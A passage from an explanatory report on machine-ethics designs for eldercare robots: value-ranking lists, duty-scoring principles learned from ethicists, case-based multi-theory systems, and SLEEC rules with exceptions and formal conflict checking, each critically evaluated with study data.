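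This problem arises because the framework fixes the goal, so the resident's ranking affects how the robot gets her to take the medicine but not whether it should try. A resident who doesn't want the medicine can't rank her refusal high enough to outweigh the goal. By contrast, everyone in Zhong and Schmiedel's study thought a resident who refused therapy should have the final decision. Poulsen and Burmeister removed the direct attempts at persuasion before the next stage.

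That stage was an online survey in August and September 2017. Of the 102 respondents, 50 completed it, and only 12 of those 50 were aged 50 to 79. According to a companion paper, the researchers recruited people through social media, so there is no reason to think many of them lived in care homes. Respondents imagined themselves as the older person in two scenarios, and the value at the top of their list changed twice in each. After each version they answered two questions: whether the robot had behaved appropriately and respected how they wanted to be treated, and whether they would trust its decision. The table shows how many answered yes, no or undecided.

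| Scenario and top value | Behaved appropriately | Would trust the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Autonomy | 45 / 2 / 3 | 40 / 4 / 6 |
| 1: Respect | 40 / 5 / 5 | 30 / 13 / 7 |
| 1: Dignity | 20 / 25 / 5 | 35 / 11 / 4 |
| 2: Privacy | 45 / 3 / 2 | 48 / 2 / 0 |
| 2: Independence | 41 / 3 / 6 | 39 / 7 / 4 |
| 2: Social connectedness | 38 / 10 / 2 | 37 / 9 / 3 |

The second scenario is the bedroom door. On average, 38 of the 50 approved of the robot's behaviour and 38 would have trusted it. Poulsen and Burmeister take this as support for the framework.

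The average doesn't show that, in the dignity case, more people thought the robot had behaved badly than well. The article describes only the door scenario, so readers can't tell what these people objected to. Only 20 people considered the decision appropriate, yet 35 would have trusted it. Perhaps some thought the robot had made the right medical choice in a rude way. A robot that put dignity first still failed to satisfy half the people whose dignity it was supposed to protect, which suggests that knowing someone's top value is not enough to know what they want.

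In the door scenario, the robot knocked in both of the first two versions, but 48 people trusted it when the reason was privacy and 39 when the reason was independence. Respondents must have been judging the explanation, or the decision not to call a carer, as well as the knock. Approval was lowest when the robot let itself in, the one case where the ranking changed its behaviour. Poulsen and Burmeister didn't include a robot that always knocked for comparison, and it might have done just as well.

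The survey also specified what respondents valued, so it couldn't test whether a robot would identify a real person's values correctly, which is the hardest part of the proposal. Poulsen, Burmeister and Tien nevertheless write that the two stages had "proven" the framework's validity. At most, the stages show that people in an online survey mostly liked the idea of a robot that had already identified their values correctly.

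### Wanting to understand the robot and to change it

When asked about the robot in general, 66% of those who completed the survey said they would need to understand how it made decisions before trusting it. Another 20% said they would trust it inherently, and 14% were undecided. Most (82%) wanted to be able to change how it made decisions.

These answers can be reconciled with the high levels of trust in the scenarios. Poulsen, Burmeister and Tien (2018) point out in *Care Robot Transparency Isn't Enough for Trust* that participants wanted transparency only when they didn't know the specifics of an interaction. In the scenarios, they had read the ranking, the situation and the robot's reasoning, so they could already follow the decisions of the robot they trusted. A resident who hears only a knock or sees the door open would not have that information.

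The companion paper, *The Ethics of Inherent Trust in Care Robots for the Elderly* by Poulsen, Burmeister and Kreps, focuses on the 12 older respondents. About a third of them would have trusted the robot inherently, compared with 16% of younger people, but ten of the 12 wanted to be able to change its decisions. The researchers worry that some older people may be so desperate for care that they would accept an untested machine, and that companies could exploit this by selling them poor robots.

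The worry is reasonable, but a third of 12 is four people, so the difference between the age groups could easily be chance. The two papers also give different figures for how many of the older respondents would be likely to use the robot: ten of the 12 in the 2019 article and 66% in the companion paper. Poulsen and Burmeister call for a study of older people in care and their carers.

### The conflicts that stay with designers

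The list can't settle the conflict that has caused the most trouble in Louis's case. Safety is an intrinsic value, so the robot would have to protect him even if he put autonomy at the top of his list. But freedom is also intrinsic, and Louis could reasonably argue that it includes the freedom to lie on his own floor without anyone calling his family. Since the robot isn't allowed to rank one intrinsic value above another, designers would have to decide for him in advance.

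Poulsen and Burmeister set out to take trade-offs away from designers, but their framework leaves designers with the most important ones and gives the older person choices that are mainly about the robot's manners. This division has some merit, since even the focus groups that put autonomy first wanted the robot to call for help after a fall. But other designs could let Louis choose how long the robot waits before calling or whom it calls, and the attentive framework has no obvious place for such a compromise.

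It is also unclear how designers should decide which values are fixed. The 2019 article treats privacy as intrinsic when a robot bathes someone and extrinsic at the bedroom door. This could be deliberate, since the researchers expect values to vary with the task. But Poulsen, Burmeister and Tien treat privacy as extrinsic even during bathing, along with comfort and emergency help, which are both on the 2019 list of intrinsic values. They look for intrinsic values in regulations, nursing codes and care standards, and treat everything else as extrinsic. Two teams consulting different codes could therefore give the same resident different rights over how she is bathed.

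In one bathing design, cameras monitor whether the person's head stays above water. To respect privacy, the robot turns its human-like eyes away and deletes the video a few hours later. The person may feel less exposed, but the cameras are still recording. Safety has already determined most of the outcome, so the person's ranking of privacy affects only the remaining choices, such as where the robot's eyes point and how long it keeps the video.

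Carer workload isn't on the list, although the article's title refers to a shortage of carers. All seven values are the resident's. When the robot decides not to call a carer to the bedroom, it does so because the resident values independence, and it would presumably make the same choice whether the carer was free or busy lifting someone. If the resident wanted both company and privacy, the robot might send a carer in, adding a visit to that carer's round. A home could add workload to the list, but the resident would then be ranking someone else's working conditions, and the framework cannot combine the resident's list with the carer's or with those of other residents who are waiting.

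### Does the robot need to be conscious?

Poulsen and Burmeister embed the ranked list in what they call computational consciousness. They use LIDA, a software model of how a mind perceives a situation, directs its attention and selects an action. LIDA draws on the psychologist Bernard Baars's theory that consciousness makes selected information available throughout the mind. They think a care robot must understand a person's situation as a carer would, but doesn't need subjective experiences. They warn that a robot without that understanding might take "good care" to mean avoiding harm, and confine people to their beds to prevent falls.

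The danger is real, but consciousness isn't an obvious remedy. Designers could forbid confinement outright, and freedom is already one of the fixed values. There is also no evidence that LIDA could do what the framework requires. Its creators had tested such software on assigning naval tasks to sailors, which Poulsen and colleagues acknowledge is far from the moral reasoning they wanted from an Attento. They also concede that "consciousness" is a misleading name for a detailed model of perception, and that designers could replace LIDA with any other system that can reorder the extrinsic values.

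Choosing LIDA also undermines the part of the proposal that respondents cared about. Poulsen and Burmeister present the ranking as a way of giving people control over the robot, but they later write that because an Attento is conscious, patients probably couldn't examine or change how it makes ethical decisions. That would disappoint both the 66% who needed to understand the robot and the 82% who wanted to be able to change it. The researchers accept that people could inspect a strict set of rules, but they reject such rules because the robot's care would then follow a theory instead of being settled in practice. A plain list that a resident could read and edit would avoid much of this difficulty without needing a theory of consciousness.

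### What became of the idea

In *Cybersecurity, value sensing robots for LGBTIQ+ elderly*, Poulsen, Fosch-Villaronga and Burmeister (2020) later renamed the robots "value sensing robots" and called the extrinsic values instrumental. Designers now make preliminary choices about these values too, after studying the person and their community, and the robot then adapts. This gives the robot a starting point on the first day, when it has no history with the person, and returns some of the trade-offs to designers.

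Their example is an older person who keeps their sexual orientation private and uses a robot for video calls. A hacker intercepts a call, discovers the secret and rings to blackmail them. The robot has learned that the person worries about trust online, so it checks callers' faces and lets only trusted contacts through. Trust is an instrumental value here, although it was an intrinsic one in 2019. An ordinary list of approved callers would also have blocked the blackmailer's call.

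Starting from a community's values also has risks. The same study draws on interviews with 17 LGBTIQ+ Australians aged 65 and over. Some felt secure only among other LGBTIQ+ people, others valued friendships outside the community, and a few wanted no connection with it. *Value sensing robots* (2020), a related conference chapter, lists "no special attention in care" among the community's key values. A robot that treated someone differently because of their group could offend them before it had learned anything about them.

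*Tackling Loneliness in Diverse Communities* (Burmeister, 2022), a set of conference slides, names safety and dignity as values that designers should build in and leave unchanged. Three years earlier, dignity was at the bottom of the example list, which helped to justify walking in on a half-dressed resident. The slides also recommend a robot animal that whimpers or barks until its owner responds, so that the owner feels needed. *Value sensitive design of social robots* (2025) reports 33 interviews with older LGBT+ adults, professionals and robot experts, and derives 16 values and further design recommendations from them.

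No one appears to have built an Attento or a value sensing robot. Poulsen, Burmeister and Kreps called the Attento a theoretical model with unproven capabilities, and later work has produced interviews and recommendations rather than a working machine. Nobody has yet measured how often such a robot would get a resident's ranking wrong, or how many questions a resident would tolerate while the robot tried to learn it.

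## Scoring each action by the duties it serves or breaks

A ranked list of values shows which value comes first for someone, but not how much of it is at stake. To account for this, the robot developed by Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, scores each possible action on each of several duties. Unlike the Attento, this robot exists, at least as a prototype. It picks the best action using a rule learned from ethicists' judgements.

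The idea of competing duties comes from the philosopher W. D. Ross, who argued in 1930 that people have several duties at once, each binding unless another outweighs it. People should keep their promises, for instance, but may break a trivial one to prevent serious harm. Ross relied on intuition to decide which duty should take priority, but a robot has no intuition, so the Andersons needed an explicit rule.

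The Andersons had first tried a simpler program, Jeremy, described in Misselhorn (2024), *Machine Ethics in Care*. Users rated how pleasant or unpleasant an action would be for each person affected, from −2 to +2, and how likely that effect was. Jeremy then recommended the action with the best balance of pleasant over unpleasant effects. The Andersons came to doubt this approach mainly because it can be unfair to individuals.

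### From what the robot perceives to what it does

A later version, developed with Vincent Berenz of the Max Planck Institute, runs in a loop. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz's *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* lists ten things the robot can perceive, including a low battery, the time for a medicine, a refusal and a patient who hasn't moved for a long while. The software uses these to fill in a table that scores six actions against seven duties. A score is positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. The robot then compares the actions in pairs, sorts them and carries out the one at the top.

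The table below shows the scores at one moment. It leaves out the duties to prevent harm, avoid a lack of interaction and prevent immobility, because every action scored 0 on all three.

| Action | Keep commitments | Stay ready for use | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge battery | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind patient | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage with patient | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
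| Warn patient | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify overseer | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Look for a task | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Here the robot reminds the patient. Adding up each row would not have picked out this action, since charging, reminding and looking for a task all total −1. The principle must therefore give more weight to keeping a commitment than to charging the battery or doing a useful errand. Oddly, reminding scores −1 for doing good, although the medicine is presumably meant to help, so the robot chooses it because it keeps a commitment rather than because it benefits the patient.

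### Learning the principle from cases

The Andersons derived the principle using GenEth, a program that questions an ethicist about particular dilemmas and works out a rule that fits the answers (Anderson and Anderson, 2014). It uses inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that searches for a logical rule covering all the correct examples and none of the incorrect ones.

Each example compares two actions. Suppose a patient refuses a medicine, and the robot can either accept the refusal or tell a carer. Each number in the table is the illustrative score for telling a carer minus the score for accepting the refusal. A higher number in the harm column means telling a carer does more to prevent harm.

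| If the patient misses the medicine | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy | Right action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They lose a small benefit | 0 | +2 | −2 | Accept |
| They come to harm | +2 | 0 | −2 | Tell a carer |
| They lose a large benefit | 0 | +4 | −2 | Tell a carer |

The program would learn from these three cases as follows.

1. It starts with a rule so general that any action counts as preferable to any other.
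2. In the first case, telling a carer should lose. The program raises the minimum difference for autonomy to −1, which rules out telling a carer (−2) but not accepting (+2).
3. In the second case, accepting should lose but still passes. The program sets a minimum of −1 for harm, which accepting (−2) fails. Telling a carer should win but fails on autonomy, so the program adds a separate clause under which a lead of 1 on harm is enough.
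4. In the third case, the program does the same for benefit. It sets a minimum of −3 and adds a clause under which a lead of 3 is enough. A lead of 2 would be too low, because telling a carer would then win the first case.

The result is the rule that the Andersons' own program learned, as Misselhorn reports it. Action A is preferable to action B if:

harm difference ≥ 1, **or** benefit difference ≥ 3, **or** (harm difference ≥ −1 **and** benefit difference ≥ −3 **and** autonomy difference ≥ −1)

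Each difference is A's score on the duty minus B's. In practice, the robot tells a carer if the patient would come to any harm or lose a large benefit, and otherwise respects the refusal.

This method needs few examples. For MedEthEx, an earlier program that advised on medical dilemmas, four cases were enough to produce a principle that gave the right answer in the other 14 possible cases. The rule is also readable, so a robot that has called a nurse can point to the clause that applied and the case behind it, whereas nobody could work out a reason from the −11 in Landuyt's corridor planner. Another reason the Andersons rejected fixed weights is that they had proved in 2006 that simple weights cannot capture how duties interact.

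The rule can rank more than two options inconsistently. Sorting works reliably only if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is also at least as good as C. The Andersons write that a principle can be used to define such an ordering, but this one doesn't guarantee it. For example, three actions might be equal on harm and autonomy and score −2, 0 and +2 on benefit. The third clause allows a gap of two points, so the worst action counts as at least as good as the middle one, and the middle one as at least as good as the best. But the rule ranks the worst below the best, which is four points ahead. A robot that sorted six actions with such a rule might choose differently depending on which pair it compared first. The six-action robot has its own principle, covering seven duties, which would need to avoid this problem.

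### A refused medicine, hour by hour

In the prototype, the robot raises or lowers the scores over time, based on five inputs from an overseer, typically a doctor. These are when the patient should take the medicine, the most harm that missing it could do, how many hours that harm would take to develop, the most good the medicine could do, and how many hours it would take to lose that benefit.

Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, imagine how this would work in an assisted living facility with a robot called EthEl. EthEl reminds a resident that he is due a medicine that will make him more comfortable, but he is in the middle of a conversation and says he will take it later. Only a small benefit is at stake, as in the first row of the table above, so EthEl accepts the delay and carries on with its rounds.

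Later, the doctor's data indicate that the resident is close to being in a lot of pain. EthEl reminds him again, but he ignores it. Accepting another delay would now violate the duty to prevent harm, so the second row applies. EthEl explains this to him and, when he doesn't agree, tells a nurse.

A simpler device might call the doctor after every third refusal, whether the resident was missing a vitamin or a heart drug. Scoring each action avoids that. It also gives a resident who is busy talking more time to respond when little depends on the answer, which seems a sensible way to treat an adult.

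The rule is less convincing when someone has a serious reason to refuse. Misselhorn describes a patient who turns down an antibiotic on religious grounds, understands the consequences and risks complications that are not too serious. Accepting the refusal scores +2 on autonomy and −1 each on harm and benefit. Continuing to persuade the patient scores −1 on autonomy and +1 each on harm and benefit. Persuasion is therefore two points ahead on each of harm and benefit, and three behind on autonomy.

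Misselhorn leaves the choice to ethicists' intuitions. The rule above favours persuasion, because a one-point advantage on harm is enough, however much autonomy the patient loses. Many ethicists would probably disagree, since medical ethics gives great weight to a competent adult's informed choice. The comparison is a little unfair, because the program learned the rule for telling a carer, not for putting pressure on a patient. But in Misselhorn's account, MedEthEx's earlier principle allowed carers to override a patient only when the violation of autonomy was slight, and the later rule lacks that limit. The later rule would also require the robot to report any fall that harmed Louis, whatever he had said about his family.

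The scores also don't show separately how likely the harm is. In the Andersons' approach, probability should affect a score before the rule uses it, while methods based on expected cost include probability directly in the calculation.

### What the prototypes did

The first demonstration used a Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall. *Robot Be Good* (Scientific American, 2010) reports that it could find a patient, walk over, bring the medicine, talk to the patient and email the overseer. It chose among only a few options, and the Andersons believed it was the first robot to use an ethical principle to determine its actions. Besides the Andersons' work, *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016) identified only one project that had given a robot moral principles, and it was by the paper's own authors. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes a simulated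 and a real robot for the care of older people. EthEl's full day of errands and reminders was a scenario rather than a trial.

The Andersons tested the learned principles by asking five ethicists 28 questions about reminders, treatment decisions, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Their answers matched the system's 123 times out of 140 (88%), and a majority agreed with it on every question. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because about 60% of the questions were cases the program had learned from, and one of the five ethicists worked on the project and agreed with the system every time. Without that person, agreement falls to 95 out of 112 (85%). *Toward machines that behave ethically better than humans do* (Pontier and Hoorn, 2012) reports that another method, a program combining duties with utilitarianism, also reproduced ethicists' judgements in health care.

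The ethicists disagreed most about whether a health worker should try again to change a patient's mind or accept the decision as final, which is close to the problem of the refused medicine. The test measured whether experts approved of decisions on paper, so it couldn't show whether an older person would find a second reminder helpful or humiliating, or whether a nurse would welcome the emails.

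This work was slow to reach commercial robots. Ramanayake and Nallur (2022) found no evidence that any robot on sale for the care of older people could reason about ethics. But similar choices now arise in products. Berlinger et al. (2026) report in *Building a Companion* that ElliQ, a companion robot, tracks its user's medicines and can notify a carer if the user feels unwell.

### Who supplies the judgements and the scores

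In *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, the philosopher Misselhorn (2019) first objects to relying on experts' moral judgments, because reasonable people weigh the same facts differently and it isn't clear what qualifies someone to make moral decisions for others. Misselhorn argues that designers should ask older people themselves and discuss the answers with them, in case years of hardship have led them to expect too little.

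The Andersons reply that their robots work in narrow areas where ethicists mostly agree, and that people find it easier to agree on how machines should treat them than on how they should treat one another. They think machines should not make decisions where ethicists disagree. That is a reasonable limit on what to build, but it's hard to apply once the robot is beside someone who has refused a pill. Leaving the person alone is a decision, and so is fetching a nurse, which scored −2 on autonomy in the table of actions. Designers therefore still have to choose what the robot does in cases where ethicists disagree.

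GenEth detects a contradiction when an ethicist gives opposite answers for two cases with identical scores. The ethicist must then correct an answer, use a finer scale or add a feature that distinguishes the cases. For example, an ethicist might want the robot to accept one resident's refusal but report another's because the second resident is confused. The case descriptions would then have to include confusion.

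This partly answers Misselhorn's second objection, that harm, benefit and autonomy are too crude because physical health, for instance, differs from mental wellbeing. The number of duties can grow, and reached seven in the version with Berenz. Privacy, dignity and carer workload are still not among them. The robot has a duty to keep its own battery charged, but calling a nurse away from another resident breaks no duty.

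Misselhorn's third objection, the most serious for a robot in someone's home, is that the program applies a rule it has learned to everyone alike. If two residents have the same prescription, the robot calls the nurse after the same number of hours, even if one is anxious about her health and the other hates fuss. The Andersons later gave some weight to public opinion, but Misselhorn thinks this merely adds the majority's view to the experts'. A survey described on the robotics website Robohub similarly sought public opinion, asking what a robot may do when a woman called Annie refuses her medicine.

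Misselhorn would instead have the robot present each user with imagined dilemmas, build a profile of that person's values from the answers and keep correcting it. The user could override any decision. The profile resembles a value priority list, except that it is based on the user's answers rather than inferred from their behaviour. Misselhorn intends it only for people living at home who can still make fundamental decisions about their lives, so it would not help a resident with advanced dementia.

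Even a perfect principle can choose the wrong action if the scores are wrong. For medicines, the most important scores come from the doctor, who has to describe the possible harm in broad terms such as "some" or "considerable". A cautious doctor might rate the harm higher than a relaxed one, and the nurse could then come hours earlier without the patient knowing why. Christopher Cloos's proposed Utilibot would instead monitor pulse, blood pressure and other signs to estimate how each action would affect the user's health. Misselhorn points out that this requires a great deal of sensitive data and that Cloos doesn't raise the question of privacy.

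The robot also has to perceive what has happened. "Refused medication" is a single item on its list, but a resident who says nothing may be refusing, may not have heard or may already have taken the pill. Each calls for a different response, and comparing duties can't correct a mistake made at this stage.

### Cases from several ethical theories

Chen, Arkin and colleagues, a group led from the Georgia Institute of Technology, doubt that any single ethical theory can guide a robot. Their system, described in *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, keeps separate sets of cases for utilitarianism, Kantian ethics, social justice theory, the ethics of care and virtue ethics, plus one for the opinions of ordinary adults. Someone selects a set in advance. The robot then finds the stored case most like the present situation and acts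 on it without first deriving a general principle.

In the example, an older person practising sorting pills makes a mistake. The robot can point out the mistake or offer false encouragement to keep the person from giving up. The cases come from 100 responses by members of the public and 22 by ethics experts, collected in early 2020. The robot considers only whether the person's performance is acceptable or poor and whether they are calm or frustrated.

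The biggest difference from the Andersons' approach is that Chen and colleagues handle disagreement by turning the survey answers into probabilities. The robot then uses these to choose its action at random. If 70% of the answers for a situation favoured false encouragement, the robot would give it about 70% of the time. Minority opinions therefore still affect what the robot does, but a person who made the same mistake on two mornings might hear the truth on only one of them, which could be dangerous if the mistake involved pills. Choosing the theory is also a value judgement, and the design doesn't let the older person make it. Chen and colleagues planned studies in which people would interact with the robot and judge whether its behaviour was acceptable.

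## Rules with exceptions that are checked and enforced while the robot runs

The Andersons' program learned its rule from ethicists' answers, whereas a group at the University of York has people write the rules in something close to ordinary English and then uses software to check them for mistakes. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method and called the rules SLEEC rules, because the norms behind them may be social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural.

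A SLEEC rule starts with a trigger, an event the robot can detect, such as a fall or mealtime. When the trigger occurs, the robot must carry out the default action. An exception clause begins with "unless" and names a condition that cancels the default or replaces it with another action. A rule may also set a time limit for how soon the robot must act or how long it must hold back. For example, a rule might require the robot to tell someone about lunch within ten minutes of it being ready, unless they are busy, in which case it reminds them later.

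### From autonomy to assent

Because no sensor can detect autonomy, Townsend and colleagues look for a proxy when they write a rule about it, something concrete that the robot can perceive or do. They developed this process for an imagined robot that helps a person get dressed at home.

1. List the principles that matter for the task. Townsend and colleagues start from W. D. Ross's duties and add principles from law, professional codes and culture. They don't rank them.
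2. Find a proxy for each principle and match it to one of the robot's abilities. Assent stands in for autonomy, and the robot can hear it through voice recognition or read it from a touch screen. Not being seen undressed stands in for privacy, and the robot can protect it by controlling the curtains. The team then writes simple rules without exceptions.
3. Ask users, carers, lawyers and others what could go wrong with each rule.
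4. Where two principles conflict, decide which matters more in that situation and add an exception.
5. Look for new problems that the exception creates, and go back to step 3 until further changes add nothing useful.

Step 2 leaves something out, as Landuyt's value hierarchy does. Assent, for example, is only a yes at one moment, and the person giving it may be tired or confused. Townsend and colleagues accept that rules capture only some features of a principle.

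The robot's abilities also limit the rules. A team can't write an exception for distress if the robot can't detect it. The team may have to add a sensor, or remove a camera that causes more problems than it solves.

### How the order of the exceptions makes the trade-off

The rule about curtains is the clearest example of the process. In its simplest form, it requires the robot to open the curtains when the person asks. But someone halfway through dressing may then be visible from the street, so Townsend and colleagues added an exception for a person who is undressed. A refusal could badly upset some people, so they added another for distress.

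| Clause | What the robot does | Values served | Values sacrificed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person asks for open curtains | Opens them | Autonomy | Privacy, if the person is undressed |
| Unless the person is undressed | Refuses and explains why | Privacy, explainability | Autonomy, psychological health |
| Unless the person is highly distressed | Opens them | Autonomy, psychological health | Privacy |

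If two exceptions to a rule apply, the last one takes precedence. Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) made this part of a formal language for the rules in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*.

Swapping the two exceptions would change the outcome only for someone both undressed and distressed. The robot opens the curtains for that person if the distress exception comes last, but refuses if the undress exception does. In either order, it opens them for anyone who is dressed and refuses anyone who is undressed and calm. The order of the exceptions therefore sets the trade-off between privacy and distress. Like a ranked list, it needs no numbers, and a carer can read it. The order applies only to this rule, so the same robot could give privacy priority in a rule about video calls.

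Because the decision is easy to read, it is also easy to criticise. The robot refuses to open the curtains for a woman who calmly says she doesn't mind who sees her, but opens them if she screams. Draper and Sorell's test of whether one could justify a restriction to a middle-aged adult would probably count against this. Adding an exception for someone who repeats the request after hearing the explanation would solve the problem. Townsend and colleagues suggest an exception for night-time, when the lights are off and nobody can see in. In a later version, described in *Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems* (Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2026), the robot warns a distressed person before opening the curtains, which at least gives them time to cover up.

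It can be hard to decide whether a rule's condition is met. For example, someone in a nightdress may or may not count as undressed. Getir Yaman and colleagues rate distress on a scale, and their robot gives way only when distress is above medium. It must then open the curtains within 60 seconds, whereas if it refuses, it must do so within 30 seconds. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) proposes fuzzy logic, in which a condition can be partly true. This suits a half-dressed person better than a yes-or-no condition, but someone still has to decide how undressed a person must be for the rule to apply.

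Distress is even harder to detect. To follow a rule meant to spare someone distress, the robot may have to monitor their heart rate, facial expression and tone of voice for signs of it. Townsend and colleagues include a separate rule that the robot must tell people when it uses emotion recognition.

### A refused call after a fall

Writing one sensible rule is easier than writing several that work together. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, show this with ALMI, a project that prepared a TIAGo robot to support a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. Potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona helped choose its tasks. The robot brings ingredients and gives reminders while the person prepares a simple pasta dish, and it calls for help in an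 emergency. The next section covers the robot's task planning. Three of its other rules were as follows.

| Trigger | Default action | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Mealtime | Tell the person within 10 minutes | If they are busy, remind them later |
| Smoke alarm | Call emergency support within 2 minutes | None |
| Person on the floor | Call emergency support within 4 minutes | If they do not assent, do not call for 4 minutes |

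The exception to the fall rule is meant to respect autonomy. Calinescu and colleagues give its length as four minutes in their table of rules but three in their discussion. The problems are the same either way, and the figures below use four minutes.

Suppose a man falls in his kitchen and tells the robot not to call anyone, and then a pan catches fire. The smoke rule requires a call within two minutes of the alarm. The fall rule forbids any call until four minutes after the fall. If the alarm goes off less than two minutes after the fall, the call is due before the ban ends, so the robot can't obey both rules.

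Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute, which always leaves the robot at least a minute to make the call. This removes the clash but has two drawbacks. The robot now has to respect a refusal for only a quarter as long after every fall, even though the clash arises only when there is smoke. It may also have to wait up to a minute before reporting a fire. Lifting the ban when the smoke alarm sounds would have avoided both drawbacks. Calinescu and colleagues give the smoke alarm priority when they describe how the robot would run the rules, but they don't write that priority into the repaired rule.

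The other flaw is worse. The ban is meant to protect people's choices, but it also applies when someone is unconscious, because the robot registers no assent. Calinescu and colleagues conclude that the robot could never call emergency services for an unresponsive person on the floor. The ban actually expires after four minutes, but nothing in the fall rule would then make the robot call.

To repair this, the robot needs a new ability. It asks whether the person is all right and uses its sensors to check for a response. With both repairs, the rule becomes:

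When a person is on the floor, the robot must call emergency support within four minutes. The exception is when the person is responsive and does not assent, in which case the robot must not call emergency support for one minute.

An unconscious person now gets help, but a conscious person who refuses it may not, even after the minute is over. In Getir Yaman and colleagues' definitions, a ban is only a waiting period. When it ends, the rule is satisfied and applies again only when its trigger recurs. The robot is then allowed to call, but it doesn't have to call or ask again. Whether it does anything may depend on whether its software reports the same person, still on the floor, as a new event, so Louis could still lie on his floor for hours with this robot beside him.

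The conditions can also change during that minute, but under the same definitions the robot checks them only once, when the trigger occurs. If a man refuses help and loses consciousness 30 seconds later, the rule does not require the robot to notice. Someone who has had a stroke might also answer the robot with a groan, which could count as a response but not as assent. The robot would then hold back when speed matters a great deal.

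The language could express a better rule. Under Getir Yaman and colleagues' rule for the dressing robot, the person has two minutes to agree to another attempt at dressing. If they don't, the robot calls support, provided they have agreed to such calls. A similar rule could give Louis ten minutes to get up before the robot called someone he had chosen. This is close to the compromise that most people in the ACCOMPANY focus groups favoured, although someone would still have to set the time limit.

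### What the checking software looks for

Calinescu and colleagues found the clash between the fall and the smoke alarm by comparing rules in pairs, and the problem with the unconscious person by examining the whole set of rules at once.

Getir Yaman and colleagues developed the pairwise method, in which software turns each rule into a model of what the rule permits at each moment. A tick of the clock counts as an event, like a fall or an alarm. The software then runs two rules side by side and tries every possible order of events. If the rules ever leave no permitted action, it reports a conflict and prints the events that led there. In the kitchen example, the conflict would occur when the smoke rule allows no further delay and the fall rule still forbids the call.

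The pairwise method also checks for redundant rules. If one rule requires a call within two minutes of a smoke alarm, another that requires a call within five minutes adds nothing. This does no harm at first, but somebody may later change one of the rules and forget the other.

The whole-set method translates all the rules into logic. To find gaps, people describe something that must not happen, and the software searches for a way it could happen even if the robot obeyed every rule. To find where the rules are too restrictive, people describe something the robot should be able to do, and the software checks whether the rules leave any way to do it. For ALMI, this was getting help for an unresponsive person, which the original rules didn't provide for.

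In *LEGOS-SLEEC*, Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025) asked eight people, including an ethicist, a lawyer, a doctor and two engineers, to write rules for several systems. They wrote 233 rules, in which the software found 40 problems. Participants complained that irrelevant readings in its reports made the cause of a conflict hard to find. The researchers simplified the reports and tested them on four people. All four resolved problems faster than with the old version, but the sample is too small to show how much faster others would be.

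For the dressing robot, five experts wrote 14 rules and the researchers added seven. The pairwise method found three conflicts and six redundancies among the 21 rules, and the experts agreed that all nine were real. The conflicts arose because different experts had written the same rule with different names for the robot's abilities, not because they disagreed on moral questions. Such conflicts could still stop a robot from acting.

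Mirani, Raimondi and Troquard (2026), in *SLEECinFRET*, extend the checking to a home's ordinary rules. In their example, a nursing home forbids its robot to open windows in freezing weather, and a SLEEC rule tells the robot to open a window when a resident asks, unless the resident is undressed. The robot can follow both rules on a mild day, but no robot could follow both when a dressed resident asks for an open window in freezing weather. The software reports this conflict and also generates tests from the rules, 13 in this case.

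The repaired rule has the robot open the window only if the resident asks and it isn't freezing. This removes the conflict by giving the home's rule priority. If the resident asks when it is freezing, the robot neither opens the window nor explains why, because the repaired rule doesn't cover that request. The software can check whether a robot is able to obey the new rules, but not whether two minutes of cold air would have hurt anyone.

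#### Errors that the checks can miss

The whole-set method checks only what people think to ask about. If nobody had written down that the ALMI robot must be able to help an unresponsive person, the software could not have checked the rules against that requirement.

Getir Yaman and colleagues' fall rule for the dressing robot seems to contain a similar mistake. It requires the robot to call support within a minute of a fall, unless the person does not assent, unless there is an emergency. They explain that the robot needs assent only when there is no emergency. But in their language, an exception with no action attached cancels the whole rule. As written, the rule therefore doesn't require a call in an emergency, even if the person asks for one. Their software correctly confirmed that the robot's design obeyed the rule, but a robot that obeys it could still leave a fallen person without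 help. Adding "in which case call support" to the last exception would fix the rule.

Checking a design against the rules can catch other mistakes. One version of the ALMI design let the robot finish its current task before responding to an emergency. The software produced a sequence in which the person fell while the robot was fetching ingredients, and the robot called for help after five minutes instead of four. In the dressing robot's design, the software found that two rules conflicted when someone fell and dressing was then abandoned. One rule required a support call within one minute of the fall, while the other delayed the call for two minutes so that the person could agree to try dressing again.

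A domain expert decided that the one-minute deadline was too strict. This is surprising because dropping the two-minute wait after a fall would have brought help sooner. The software can detect that two demands are incompatible, but people have to decide which one to relax, and they may choose badly.

The software checks a model of the design, so a robot that passes may still mishear a refusal. Ribeiro, Calinescu and Cavalcanti (2026) teach the whole method using a dressing robot in *The SLEEC Framework for Normative Requirements Engineering*, and the final step there also checks design models.

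The checks can also be slow. Getir Yaman and colleagues needed up to 2,300 seconds (about 38 minutes) to search the dressing robot's rules for conflicts and redundancies. When they made every deadline eight times as long, the redundancy check on the full set of rules didn't finish within six hours. Such delays are acceptable before a robot enters a home, but would be awkward for a nurse who wanted to change a rule during a shift.

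### Applying the rules during an exercise session

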